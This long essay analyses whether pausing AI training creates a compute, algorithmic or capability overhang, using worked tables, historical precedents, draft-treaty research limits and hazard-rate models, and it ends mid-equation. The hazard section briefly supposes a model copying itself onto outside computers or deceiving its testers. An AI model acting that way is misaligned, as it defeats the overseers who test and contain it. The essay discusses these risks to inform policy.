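Sam Altman gave the best-known version of the argument for building early in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI considered an early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest combination. An early arrival seemed more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", he wrote, and a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

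If the first AGI needs a large share of the world's chips, nobody can run thousands of copies of it until factories make more chips. If it arrives ten years later, there may already be enough chips to run that many copies.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call hardware overhang a pretty bad argument for racing ahead. They think an AI that needed much of the world's compute might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which would allow a thousand faster successors to run. They see a lot of room for improvement because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

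They also point out that if training takes the most hardware, that hardware becomes free once training ends. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman for the research group AI Impacts, estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors (the chips most AI runs on), but that the finished model could probably run on about eight. The same chips could therefore have run some 1,250 copies. The reader added that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the gap widens as models grow. If that pattern holds for AGI, developing it early would not prevent Bostrom's overhang, because the training run would create one.

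Yudkowsky and Soares also call Altman's argument an excuse, since he went on to build computing hardware as fast as he could. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* makes the same complaint, and its author later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason to oppose the deals, because they add to the chips that a new AGI could use to expand.

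An early AGI would give researchers more months during takeoff but fewer years before it. Even if its premises are true, the argument doesn't show that this trade is worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares think it clearly isn't, because nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and growing more AIs sooner doesn't solve that.

### A two-year pause, worked through

Stein-Perlman compares two simple accounts of what happens when a company stops doing larger training runs and later resumes them. Progress might continue at its old rate, so that every later advance is delayed by the length of the pause, or it might jump to where it would have been without the pause. He thinks the actual result would be somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

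Suppose the compute in the largest training run grows fourfold every year until a worldwide ban stops all new training for two years, while chip production continues as before. When the ban ends, companies have enough hardware for a run 16 times as large as their last one. The table shows when they reach each level of compute, measured against the largest run before the ban and ignoring the time a run takes. In the middle case, compute grows 16-fold a year after the ban until it catches up with the original fourfold-a-year trend.

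| Training compute | No pause | Resume at old rate | Catch up gradually | Jump to old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | year 1 | year 3 | year 2.5 | skipped |
| 16 times | year 2 | year 4 | year 3 | year 2 |
| 64 times | year 3 | year 5 | year 3.5 | year 3 |
| 256 times | year 4 | year 6 | year 4 | year 4 |

If progress resumes at the old rate, researchers gain two years and still see every intermediate model. If it jumps, they spend two years with one generation of models and then go straight to a system trained with 16 times as much compute, without the year they would otherwise have had with the fourfold model. GPT-4 was trained with roughly 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, according to outside estimates, so a 16-fold jump is about two thirds of that step on a logarithmic scale.

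A pause delays some levels of capability even if AI jumps straight to where it would have been once training resumes. With a two-year pause, a model that companies would have built after one year arrives a year late, because they have to wait for the ban to end, while a model due after the second year arrives on time. If dangerous AI is equally likely to be due at any point in the next ten years, the pause has a 20% chance of postponing it, by a year on average.

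The fourfold growth figure is illustrative. The AI Futures Project's model assumes compute grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold. If compute grows by a factor g each year and a pause lasts T years, the gap at the end is g^T, so small differences in growth matter a lot for long pauses and very little for short ones.

| Length of pause | Gap at fourfold growth | Gap at 2.8-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
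| 6 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 172 times |

Compute overhang is therefore a minor objection to a step like Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, but a more serious one to the multi-year pauses that some of Anthropic's critics want, provided that compute keeps growing throughout.

### Heninger's search for precedents

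In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, also writing for AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old curve after an interruption. He concluded in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that there were none.

He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled. He looked for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. To count as an overhang, the pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from inputs that had improved during the pause.

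The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, someone fitted one to a car, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It still fell short of the old trend and then stalled again. Heninger notes that few people put much money into such cars, so people working on a more important technology might have used jet engines sooner.

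Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern even better, with a pause and then a full return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, and the delayed generation needed three at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, whenever physicists found a new design.

Heninger also looked at a ban, Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933). Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers could have returned with much lower prices. He found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices had collapsed.

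He also considered nuclear power, which got steadily cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict a millionfold drop.

A reader of Heninger's post proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. The treaty restricted battleships between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, American aircraft carrier strength then rose more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found an apparent overhang in the tonnage of the US navy, perhaps the Italian one, and no other great power's. A naval historian convinced him that the figures were unreliable, some by a factor of ten. Navies also grow mostly because of wars, so the war would explain the growth in carrier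 strength without any overhang.

The survey is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because most of the technologies in it were never interrupted from outside and so can't show what happens after an interruption. Very few of Heninger's cases involve a restraint that somebody later lifted, and one of them, the land speed record, did partly catch up. He still considers an overhang plausible for AI, but thinks it more likely that progress would resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all.

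Stored-up inputs can produce rapid growth even without a ban. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that the World Wide Web spread so fast because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place, and that the current AI boom likewise drew on a chip industry that was enormous before ChatGPT. Neither case shows what happens to the inputs when a government stops their largest customer from using them.

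### Whether chips and money keep coming

The jet engine improved during the pause in land speed records because aircraft makers wanted it, and racing cars were a negligible part of the market. Heninger points out that AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so a ban on AI progress would probably slow progress in chips.

An essay written in August 2023 and published in 2024 goes further, arguing that a pause would reduce investment in chip research, factories, data centres and AI research, and discourage people from entering the field. Each of these inputs limits how fast companies can improve their models. A spike in progress after the pause would be more plausible if the pause held back only one of them.

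Several readers disagreed. They argued that chipmakers also sell to gamers, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep growing. One thought that spending on chip research would take years to fall because of existing commitments. Another calculated that after a three-year pause a given budget would buy 64 times as much compute, and that better algorithms and growing budgets would bring the total increase to about 32,000-fold. The 64 comes from three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. But the two cards the reader compared came out about two years apart, so three generations would probably take closer to six years than three.

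The size of the overhang depends on the kind of restraint. If a law shut down AI systems, much of the demand for chips would vanish. Under the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, the share of a company's chips that serves customers would rise from 19% to 51% in their illustration, and sales would keep paying for new hardware. If the cap were later removed, the company could return capability research from 19% to 64% of its chips, an immediate 3.4-fold increase on top of any growth in its total stock. But it would have to take those chips from paying customers, which is a reason to expect a slower return.

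Construction already under way also tends to continue when investment falls. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the research firm Capital Economics cited long project timelines as one reason why a retreat from AI investment would not hit the US economy harder. The firm expects equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and Korea to suffer more. If a pause had similar effects, data centres under construction would still open in its first year or two, while orders for later equipment fell. A one-year pause might then leave nearly the full overhang for its length, while a five-year pause might leave far less than the thousandfold gap in the table.

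### The argument that investment would not recover

Some people oppose a pause because they expect slow progress after it, rather than a jump. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues that only two basic forces drive AI: growing investment and Moore's law, the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Investment is the faster of the two, but it depends on debt prices and market sentiment, and will be hard to restart once it loses momentum. A pause therefore probably means an *AI winter*, a long period of scarce funding, with only Moore's law driving progress.

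The prediction greatly changes the worked example. If training compute only doubled every two years from the start of the pause, the gap at the end would be twofold instead of 16-fold. Companies would reach the 16-fold level in year 8, rather than in year 2 without the pause, so a two-year pause would delay it by six years. This is an extreme case because it ignores better algorithms and assumes that investment never recovers, but it shows that companies might not catch up after a pause.

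Some evidence suggests that investment in AI is fragile. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the year to September. By the end of November, the investor David Cahn was writing in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026) that the AI market had been falling steeply because investors had decided that spending on data centres and equipment was unsustainable, even though AI was improving faster than ever. Investors who leave may not wait for AI to become legal again. A reader commenting on *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a post about two years of drastic limits on AI development, expected investors to move into the next-best industry, with physical investment and workers' skills following more slowly.

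Cahn's account also counts against part of wolajacy's argument. If investment is about to fall anyway, a pause would not cause the slowdown, and the fourfold growth in the no-pause column would not happen.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She and wolajacy could both be partly right, since investors might return after a few years but be more cautious, as Heninger expects when a ban has reduced excitement about a technology.

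Wolajacy treats a lost boom as a disaster because, on this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who wants decades of delay could welcome the same forecast. But a critic cannot consistently object to the same pause both because AI would leap ahead afterward and because it would stagnate. The two dangers call for different policies, and the critic has to say which is more likely.

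### Whether spending had already reached its limit

In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (May 2023), Lukas Gloor divides the growth of training runs into two phases. In the first, the ramp-up, runs grow because companies spend more and chips get cheaper. The second begins once the leading company is spending as much as it is ever willing to. After that, runs can grow only as chips get cheaper, apart from a small effect of general economic growth.

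People who want large training runs now to make takeoff slower later assume that transformative AI will arrive after the ramp-up in spending, when companies would have no reserve of money to spend on a sudden breakthrough. If it arrives during the ramp-up, companies can still multiply their compute by paying for more, whether or not anyone has paused. In that case, hurrying brings the danger closer and does almost nothing to slow takeoff. Gloor thought it unwise to be confident that AI would take long enough for the argument to work. He also thought that slowing too late could be irrecoverable, while slowing too early might still turn out fine.

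If Cahn is right that spending has reached unsustainable levels, the ramp-up may end soon, and the argument for large runs is stronger than it was in 2023. But a pause would then open a smaller gap, because with budgets at their limit, compute would grow only as chips improve. At the pace of Moore's law, a two-year pause would leave a twofold gap.

### Using sixteen times the compute at once

Developers need to know how to use their chips as well as have them. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if trained with the same amount of compute in 2018. The larger the difference, the less a stock of chips can achieve by itself. He expects a company to do better at a very large training run if it did one a tenth the size the year before, although he doesn't know how much better.

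Stronger models also support further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and talented staff, producing useful data and speeding up research. A company that trains nothing new for two years misses much of this. Stein-Perlman concludes that a full return to the old curve is even less realistic than it first appears. However, better algorithms found during the pause would help the company catch up.

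A cautious company could still catch up quickly. Suppose it quadruples its training compute with each run and each run takes three months. It finishes a run with four times the original compute three months after the ban ends, and one with 16 times after six months. After nine months it is back on the old curve, which has by then reached about 45 times the original level. Without the pause, companies would have taken 33 months to reach that level. If each run took six months, or if the first ones failed, catching up would take much longer.

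The speed of catch-up also affects how much of its lead a company loses by pausing alone. A company that can jump back to the old curve loses little, while one that can only resume at its old rate loses the full length of the pause. So the larger the overhang someone expects, the less they should worry that the company will fall permanently behind its rivals, and vice versa.

### Sudden and gradual endings

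An overhang does no harm while companies cannot use it. Stein-Perlman therefore considers it a problem only if a limit ends suddenly or companies find a way round the limit. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a foreign rival's success. A new government with different views might also repeal it.

Heninger thinks most restrictions don't end that way. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. When authorities lift a ban, they often replace it with other restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). In 1975 the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before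 the halt.

This evidence may not apply to a pause that the world's governments adopt because they fear one another's AI. Such a pause might collapse in a crisis, when every government would want to use all its chips immediately. Some companies might prefer a pause that is easy to end. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) favours one in which a single company stops training and starts again if the others don't follow. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products, so the company would keep the people it needs to catch up.

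Regulators can plan in advance how a limit on training will end. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually, or audits of training runs in place of a limit with an expiry date. Under a rising ceiling, companies would have to build the intermediate models even if they had the chips to skip them. He adds that some ways of slowing AI create no such overhang, such as raising the price of compute and slowing the spread of ideas. One reader who debated the 2024 essay preferred to delay new chip factories, because time lost in opening a large factory is much harder to make up than time lost in software.

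### When an overhang makes a pause harmful

The 2024 essay argues that people often confuse two claims: that an overhang would make a pause less useful, and that it would make a pause worse than doing nothing. The second claim needs much more support. A pause directly postpones dangerous AI, while faster progress afterwards is a side effect, so the essay puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the side effect is larger.

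The essay also considers how long companies would take to use up the overhang. People who fear a spike usually think that researchers will learn most in a short period just before superintelligence, perhaps a couple of years. A pause shortens that period only if companies then get through it faster than they would have without the pause. According to the essay, companies probably couldn't use up a large overhang within months, because many of the steps have to happen in order.

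The cautious company in the earlier example shows how both claims could be tested. Without a pause, researchers would work with today's models for 12 months and the fourfold model for another 12 before the 16-fold model arrived. With the pause, they would work with today's models for 27 months and the fourfold model for only three, so the 16-fold model would arrive in month 30, six months late. Catch-up would cancel most of the two-year delay, making the pause much less useful than it looks.

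Researchers have gained 15 months with today's models and lost nine with a stronger one. By the break-even rule, they are worse off only if a month with the stronger model is worth more than about 1.7 months with today's. Christiano's implied average for 2023 was below two, so on these invented dates researchers could end up better or worse off.

One reader accepted the 2024 essay's argument for a complete halt to AI research but thought governments would never impose one. If they stopped only the largest training runs, work on chips and algorithms would continue almost as before, and the reader guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. The essay's argument relies on investment and research slowing across the whole industry, which a narrow ban on training might not achieve.

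## Algorithmic overhang and abilities left unused

Training methods, like chips, can accumulate while a restraint on AI is in force. Researchers may keep finding better methods that the law stops them from using on a large scale. This unused stock is an *algorithmic overhang*. There may also be a *capability overhang*, meaning abilities that existing models have but nobody has drawn out. For instance, a chatbot might turn out to be able to run a week-long project once somebody writes the software that lets it try.

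Unused algorithms and unused abilities can both speed up progress after a restraint ends, and both can weaken the restraint while it is in force. For example, a company can apply a better algorithm to whatever training is still legal, whereas chips that a law keeps out of training do nothing for capabilities.

### What a fixed limit allows as methods improve

Regulators can't measure danger directly, so a limit on training usually sets a maximum number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. That is about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.

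Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year, the historical rate the draft relies on. After one year, a run at the legal limit would produce a model that initially required 3 × 10^24 operations. After three years, it would produce one that initially required 27 × 10^24, even though the limit had not changed. To keep capabilities level, regulators would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

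More generally, suppose methods improve by a factor a each year, and a dangerous model would need N times the legal compute with today's methods. The limit then keeps that model out of reach for

log N / log a

years. Estimates of a differ widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets this beside two other estimates, and all three imply halving times of six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, implies a halving every two months. It tracks the least training compute with which anyone has reached each score on a broad index of model ability. At the other extreme, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement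 of only 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Limit holds if danger needs 10 times the legal compute | Limit holds if danger needs 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*) | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.8 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 7 months | just over a year |

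The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest estimate leaves out gains from better training data. The highest covers everything that helps a latecomer match a level others have already reached, so it may be the most relevant to a secret project trying to catch up with leaders who have paused.

Carlsmith applies the eight-month halving time to such a project. With a tenth of the leaders' compute, it would catch up in a little over two years, and with a hundredth, in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people would work on AI, with less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

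Governments would also find such a project hard to detect. A data centre is large and uses a lot of electricity, whereas a few researchers can work on algorithms almost anywhere. Carlsmith writes that the United States might be sure China was building no new data centres and still not know whether a secret research programme was using chips that inspectors had missed. He finds the surveillance needed to rule this out frightening in itself. Governments that can't rule it out have a reason to run secret programmes of their own, which makes any agreement less stable. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could still hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years if its compute limits tightened over time, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

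### Do better methods need large computers?

The figures in the table hold only if methods keep improving at the same rate under a limit. Progress may not continue at that rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in large models.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total at small scale was below a hundredfold.

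They found most of the missing gain in changes whose benefit grows with compute. The largest was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which almost all language models now use. A small transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend continues to the scale of 2023 models, it implies a gain of about 350 times. The switch and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

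A gain of less than a hundredfold over eleven years works out to at most about 1.5 times a year. If a cap had kept every developer at small scale throughout that period, a tenfold safety margin would have lasted more than five years instead of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also argues that algorithms would have appeared to improve far less if compute had not grown. Ho has since endorsed the main finding, with some reservations about details.

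However, the finding rests on a long extrapolation. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and small errors in the LSTM's trend would change the 350-fold figure substantially. The analysis also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

A method that takes a lot of compute to benefit from may take little to invent. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the research that introduced each. About half could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways of doing the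 same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a revolutionary change, and it leaves out failed experiments. But the transformer took little computation to invent. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/250 of the level at which monitoring of a training run would start under the draft treaty. Sixteen H100s, the most the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, could do that much computation in less than an hour.

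A cap might hold back the benefits of a new method without preventing its discovery. A successor to the transformer might look eight times as efficient in the small experiments a strict cap allowed, then turn out to be hundreds of times as efficient once the cap was lifted. The cap would have worked well while it lasted, but ending it suddenly would be more dangerous than the progress measured under it suggested.

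Researchers under a cap might also overlook such a method. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models with two groups of techniques. The techniques expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The smallest models got worse with the techniques expected to help mainly at large scale, so a researcher who could test only small models might have rejected those techniques. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop all of it.

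Research also requires increasing amounts of computation. Among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that needed substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, a typical one will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap that would have done little to slow research in 2020 could then slow it considerably.

A compute cap would have less effect if progress comes mainly from better training data, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues. AI companies pay specialists to write and label examples, which depends more on people than on chips. The essay puts the annual revenue of two labelling firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each and includes a guess that such spending may be growing three- or fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that most older collections of web text differ in efficiency by no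 more than a factor of three, which suggests a smaller role for data. But that comparison covers general web text, so it is weak evidence about examples written to teach a particular skill.

### A treaty that restricts research

Because a compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as gradual improvement, since Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone with about two years' worth of ordinary progress. They also worry that someone will find an entirely different approach to AI that works with far less compute.

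Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they greatly raise capabilities or cut the compute required;
- ways to spread training across many small sites, or otherwise get round the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

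To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in monitored training runs, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

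These checks would probably catch a large programme that hired well-known researchers, but Scher and colleagues admit that they would be much less likely to catch a handful of people pursuing an unusual idea on ordinary computers. The restrictions on chip research would reduce the amount of hardware that accumulates during a long pause.

Seven months later, Barnett (2026) asked in *The Closing Window* which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He rated each by how easily governments could undo it. They could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, but would find it difficult to track down chips that had already spread around the world. Undoing algorithmic progress would be "almost impossible", because nobody can make a published method secret again. If methods improve until one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model, limits on compute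 will no longer work.

Barnett thinks governments that want to hold AI back for more than a few months will probably need some limits on research. For now, he instead recommends inexpensive preparations, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor their use and requiring companies to report what their models can do. At the fastest rate in the table, governments would have months to decide whether to limit research, but they would have longer if Carlsmith is right that compute limits alone could hold for a few years.

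Interviews also work only while people do the research. Once a model can do it, a government would have to monitor everyone able to run that model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because nobody can yet prove that no copies remain. On this argument, a restraint that starts after AI has automated AI research will be much harder to enforce than one that starts before.

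### Useful techniques that nobody has tried

A ban on research into general methods would create a problem for alignment research, because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable. Training on human feedback is the standard example. In 2023, Christiano defended his work on it with an argument about overhang.

If safety researchers had avoided the technique because it makes models more useful, AI would have looked less impressive for a while, and companies might have invested less. But the idea is fairly obvious and quick to apply, so somebody would soon have tried it, and models would then have improved abruptly. Christiano applied the same reasoning to *language-model agents*, systems in which a model plans, uses tools and works through a task in many steps. If developers neglect agents while building ever larger models, the first good agent will run on a much stronger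 model, and people will have had no practice with weaker agents.

Christiano thought leaving techniques unused was an especially poor way to slow AI down. A company can adopt an overlooked training trick within weeks, far sooner than it could make up for a delayed chip factory, so the catch-up share is close to 1. Nearly all the months gained early are then lost later, when he expected them to be worth more.

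This unused ability can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models cost much more to run. AI could therefore still progress considerably during a pause that stopped companies from training new models but let them improve old ones.

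The draft treaty partly addresses this by limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of them were free to download. Governments can't stop people from running downloaded models, but they might prevent large modifications. The limit would not cover better instructions, better tools or running a model for longer. Barnett warns that if running models for longer makes them dangerous enough, governments may have to monitor their use as well as their training.

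### Conjecture's reply

In a 2023 reply to Christiano, the AI safety company Conjecture argued that there is no clear line between removing a capability overhang and discovering a new capability, so anyone who draws out a model's hidden abilities is speeding up AI. Its example was *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and that this delay drastically slowed progress.

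Christiano doubted this history. He thought the method spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it. In his view, any delay in spreading the idea had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive.

If he is right about that case, his own argument is weaker too. When developers find obvious techniques as soon as models can use them, no large stock of unused techniques builds up, and safety researchers gain little by hurrying to use it up. The argument from overhang holds only if people would neglect some techniques for a long time and then adopt them quickly.

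Another alignment researcher pointed out that Christiano had never denied that drawing out abilities is progress, but had claimed that it also has the benefit of leaving less to come out suddenly later. A commenter who worked at OpenAI tried to specify when this benefit would clearly outweigh the downside. It would have to be almost certain that somebody would find the ability eventually, and finding it early must not change later progress by attracting extra investment or inspiring further discoveries. The commenter thought these conditions rarely hold, and that losing time usually matters more than closing an overhang.

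Conjecture also wanted a higher standard of proof for any argument in favour of advancing capabilities, because people already gain money and prestige from believing such arguments. Christiano instead estimated the harm from speeding up AI at between 1% and 10% of the value of typical safety research, and his own guess was nearer 1%. On those figures, a researcher choosing between two equally useful safety projects should pick the one that advances capabilities less, but should not give up a clearly better project to avoid advancing capabilities.

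### Does a small early gain compound?

Conjecture argued that even a slight advance now could bring catastrophe much closer. It drew a rising curve and a second curve slightly above it that reached the danger level far sooner. One reader noticed that the "slight" advance in the drawing equaled a third to a half of the time remaining.

On a plain exponential, an early gain does not grow into a larger gain in time. Let capability be

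C(t) = C₀ · e^(gt),

so that it reaches a dangerous level M at time ln(M/C₀)/g. Moving the world forward by one year multiplies C₀ by e^g, which makes that time exactly one year shorter. The same is true of every other milestone.

For example, suppose capability starts at 1, doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 1,024. That happens in year 10, or in year 9 with a one-year advance. By year 9, the world without the advance has reached only 512. The capability gap between the two worlds has grown from 1 to 512, which is why the drawing looks alarming, but the faster world is still only one year ahead.

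The commenter from OpenAI agreed but suspected that early gains might matter more if growth speeds up, as it could when AI improves AI. One simple version is *hyperbolic* growth, in which capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. A one-year advance along that curve still brings each later milestone forward by one year. But a 10% improvement in capability removes about 9% of the time left, which is about 11 months with ten years to go and only about one month with one year to go. On the exponential in the example, a 10% improvement saves about seven weeks whenever it comes.

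Conjecture's fear is therefore reasonable if growth is hyperbolic and the improvement comes early. When growth doesn't follow these simple curves, an advance can shrink, as in Christiano's example of a one-year advance that brings dangerous AI only half a year closer. It can also grow if early success attracts investment that would not otherwise have come.

### Institutions that have not met an ability

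Unused abilities may also leave society unprepared. People learn to handle a technology largely by dealing with it, so banks, courts and governments are unlikely to adapt to something they have never seen an AI do. Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could backfire, because AI progress might build up out of sight and then reach a civilisation that had not adjusted.

If software gradually got better at imitating voices, banks that identify telephone customers by voice would see a few frauds, then more, and would change their checks. If the same ability arrived all at once after a two-year pause, the banks would have had no warning, and criminals could use it against every bank that still relied on voice.

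This supports letting people outside AI companies see what models can do. It gives much less support to drawing out new abilities in private, because institutions such as banks can't learn from experiments they never hear about. If a pause keeps existing models in use, as the draft treaty would, institutions get more time to adapt to those models, but not to methods that researchers discover in the meantime.

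Conjecture objected that nobody knows in advance which abilities are safe to release. A technique that does no harm in one model may be dangerous in the next, and once it is public, developers will build it into every later model. Widespread use of AI can also make it harder to hold back. Barnett expects that as people come to depend on AI at work and in daily life, they will see more clearly what they would lose by holding it back, and AI companies will gain more influence over whether that happens.

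## Adding up the risk in formal models

A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it can also keep dangerous AI systems in use for longer and speed up the progress that follows. Several researchers have built mathematical models that add these effects together. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the totals are very uncertain, but the calculations help identify which guesses determine whether a delay reduces the total risk.

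### Hazard rates, and two kinds of hazard

A *hazard rate* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − exp(−H),

or about 11% in this case. P is smaller than H because the later months matter only if the world gets through the earlier ones. The difference grows with the danger. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, and halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50%.

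In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished two sources of danger. *State hazard* builds up for as long as models of a given capability exist. For example, a model that could copy itself onto outside computers has another chance to do so every month it is in service. *Step hazard* comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A newly trained model might deceive its testers in a way no earlier model could, and that danger may be the same whether the company trained it in March or September.

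Suppose a company plans ten upgrades, each with a step hazard of 0.02, and the models in service have a state hazard of 0.01 a month.

| | State hazard | Step hazard | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upgrade every month | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 26% |
| An upgrade every two months, nothing learned | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| An upgrade every two months, research halves all hazards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |

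Going half as fast adds ten months of state hazard and, by itself, leaves the step hazard unchanged. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if the company uses the extra time to cut both hazards by more than a quarter.

### Gan's model of takeoff

Economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents the most detailed model of this kind, which follows an AI company through takeoff. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI has fully automated coding, to 1 at the end of takeoff. The company divides its compute, K, among customers, capability research (a share x) and safety research (a share s). Three equations describe what happens next.

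dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Capability rises faster if the company spends more compute on capability research, or if its current model is a better researcher, which φ measures. Gan sets ε to one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start.

dS/dt = σ · y(s)

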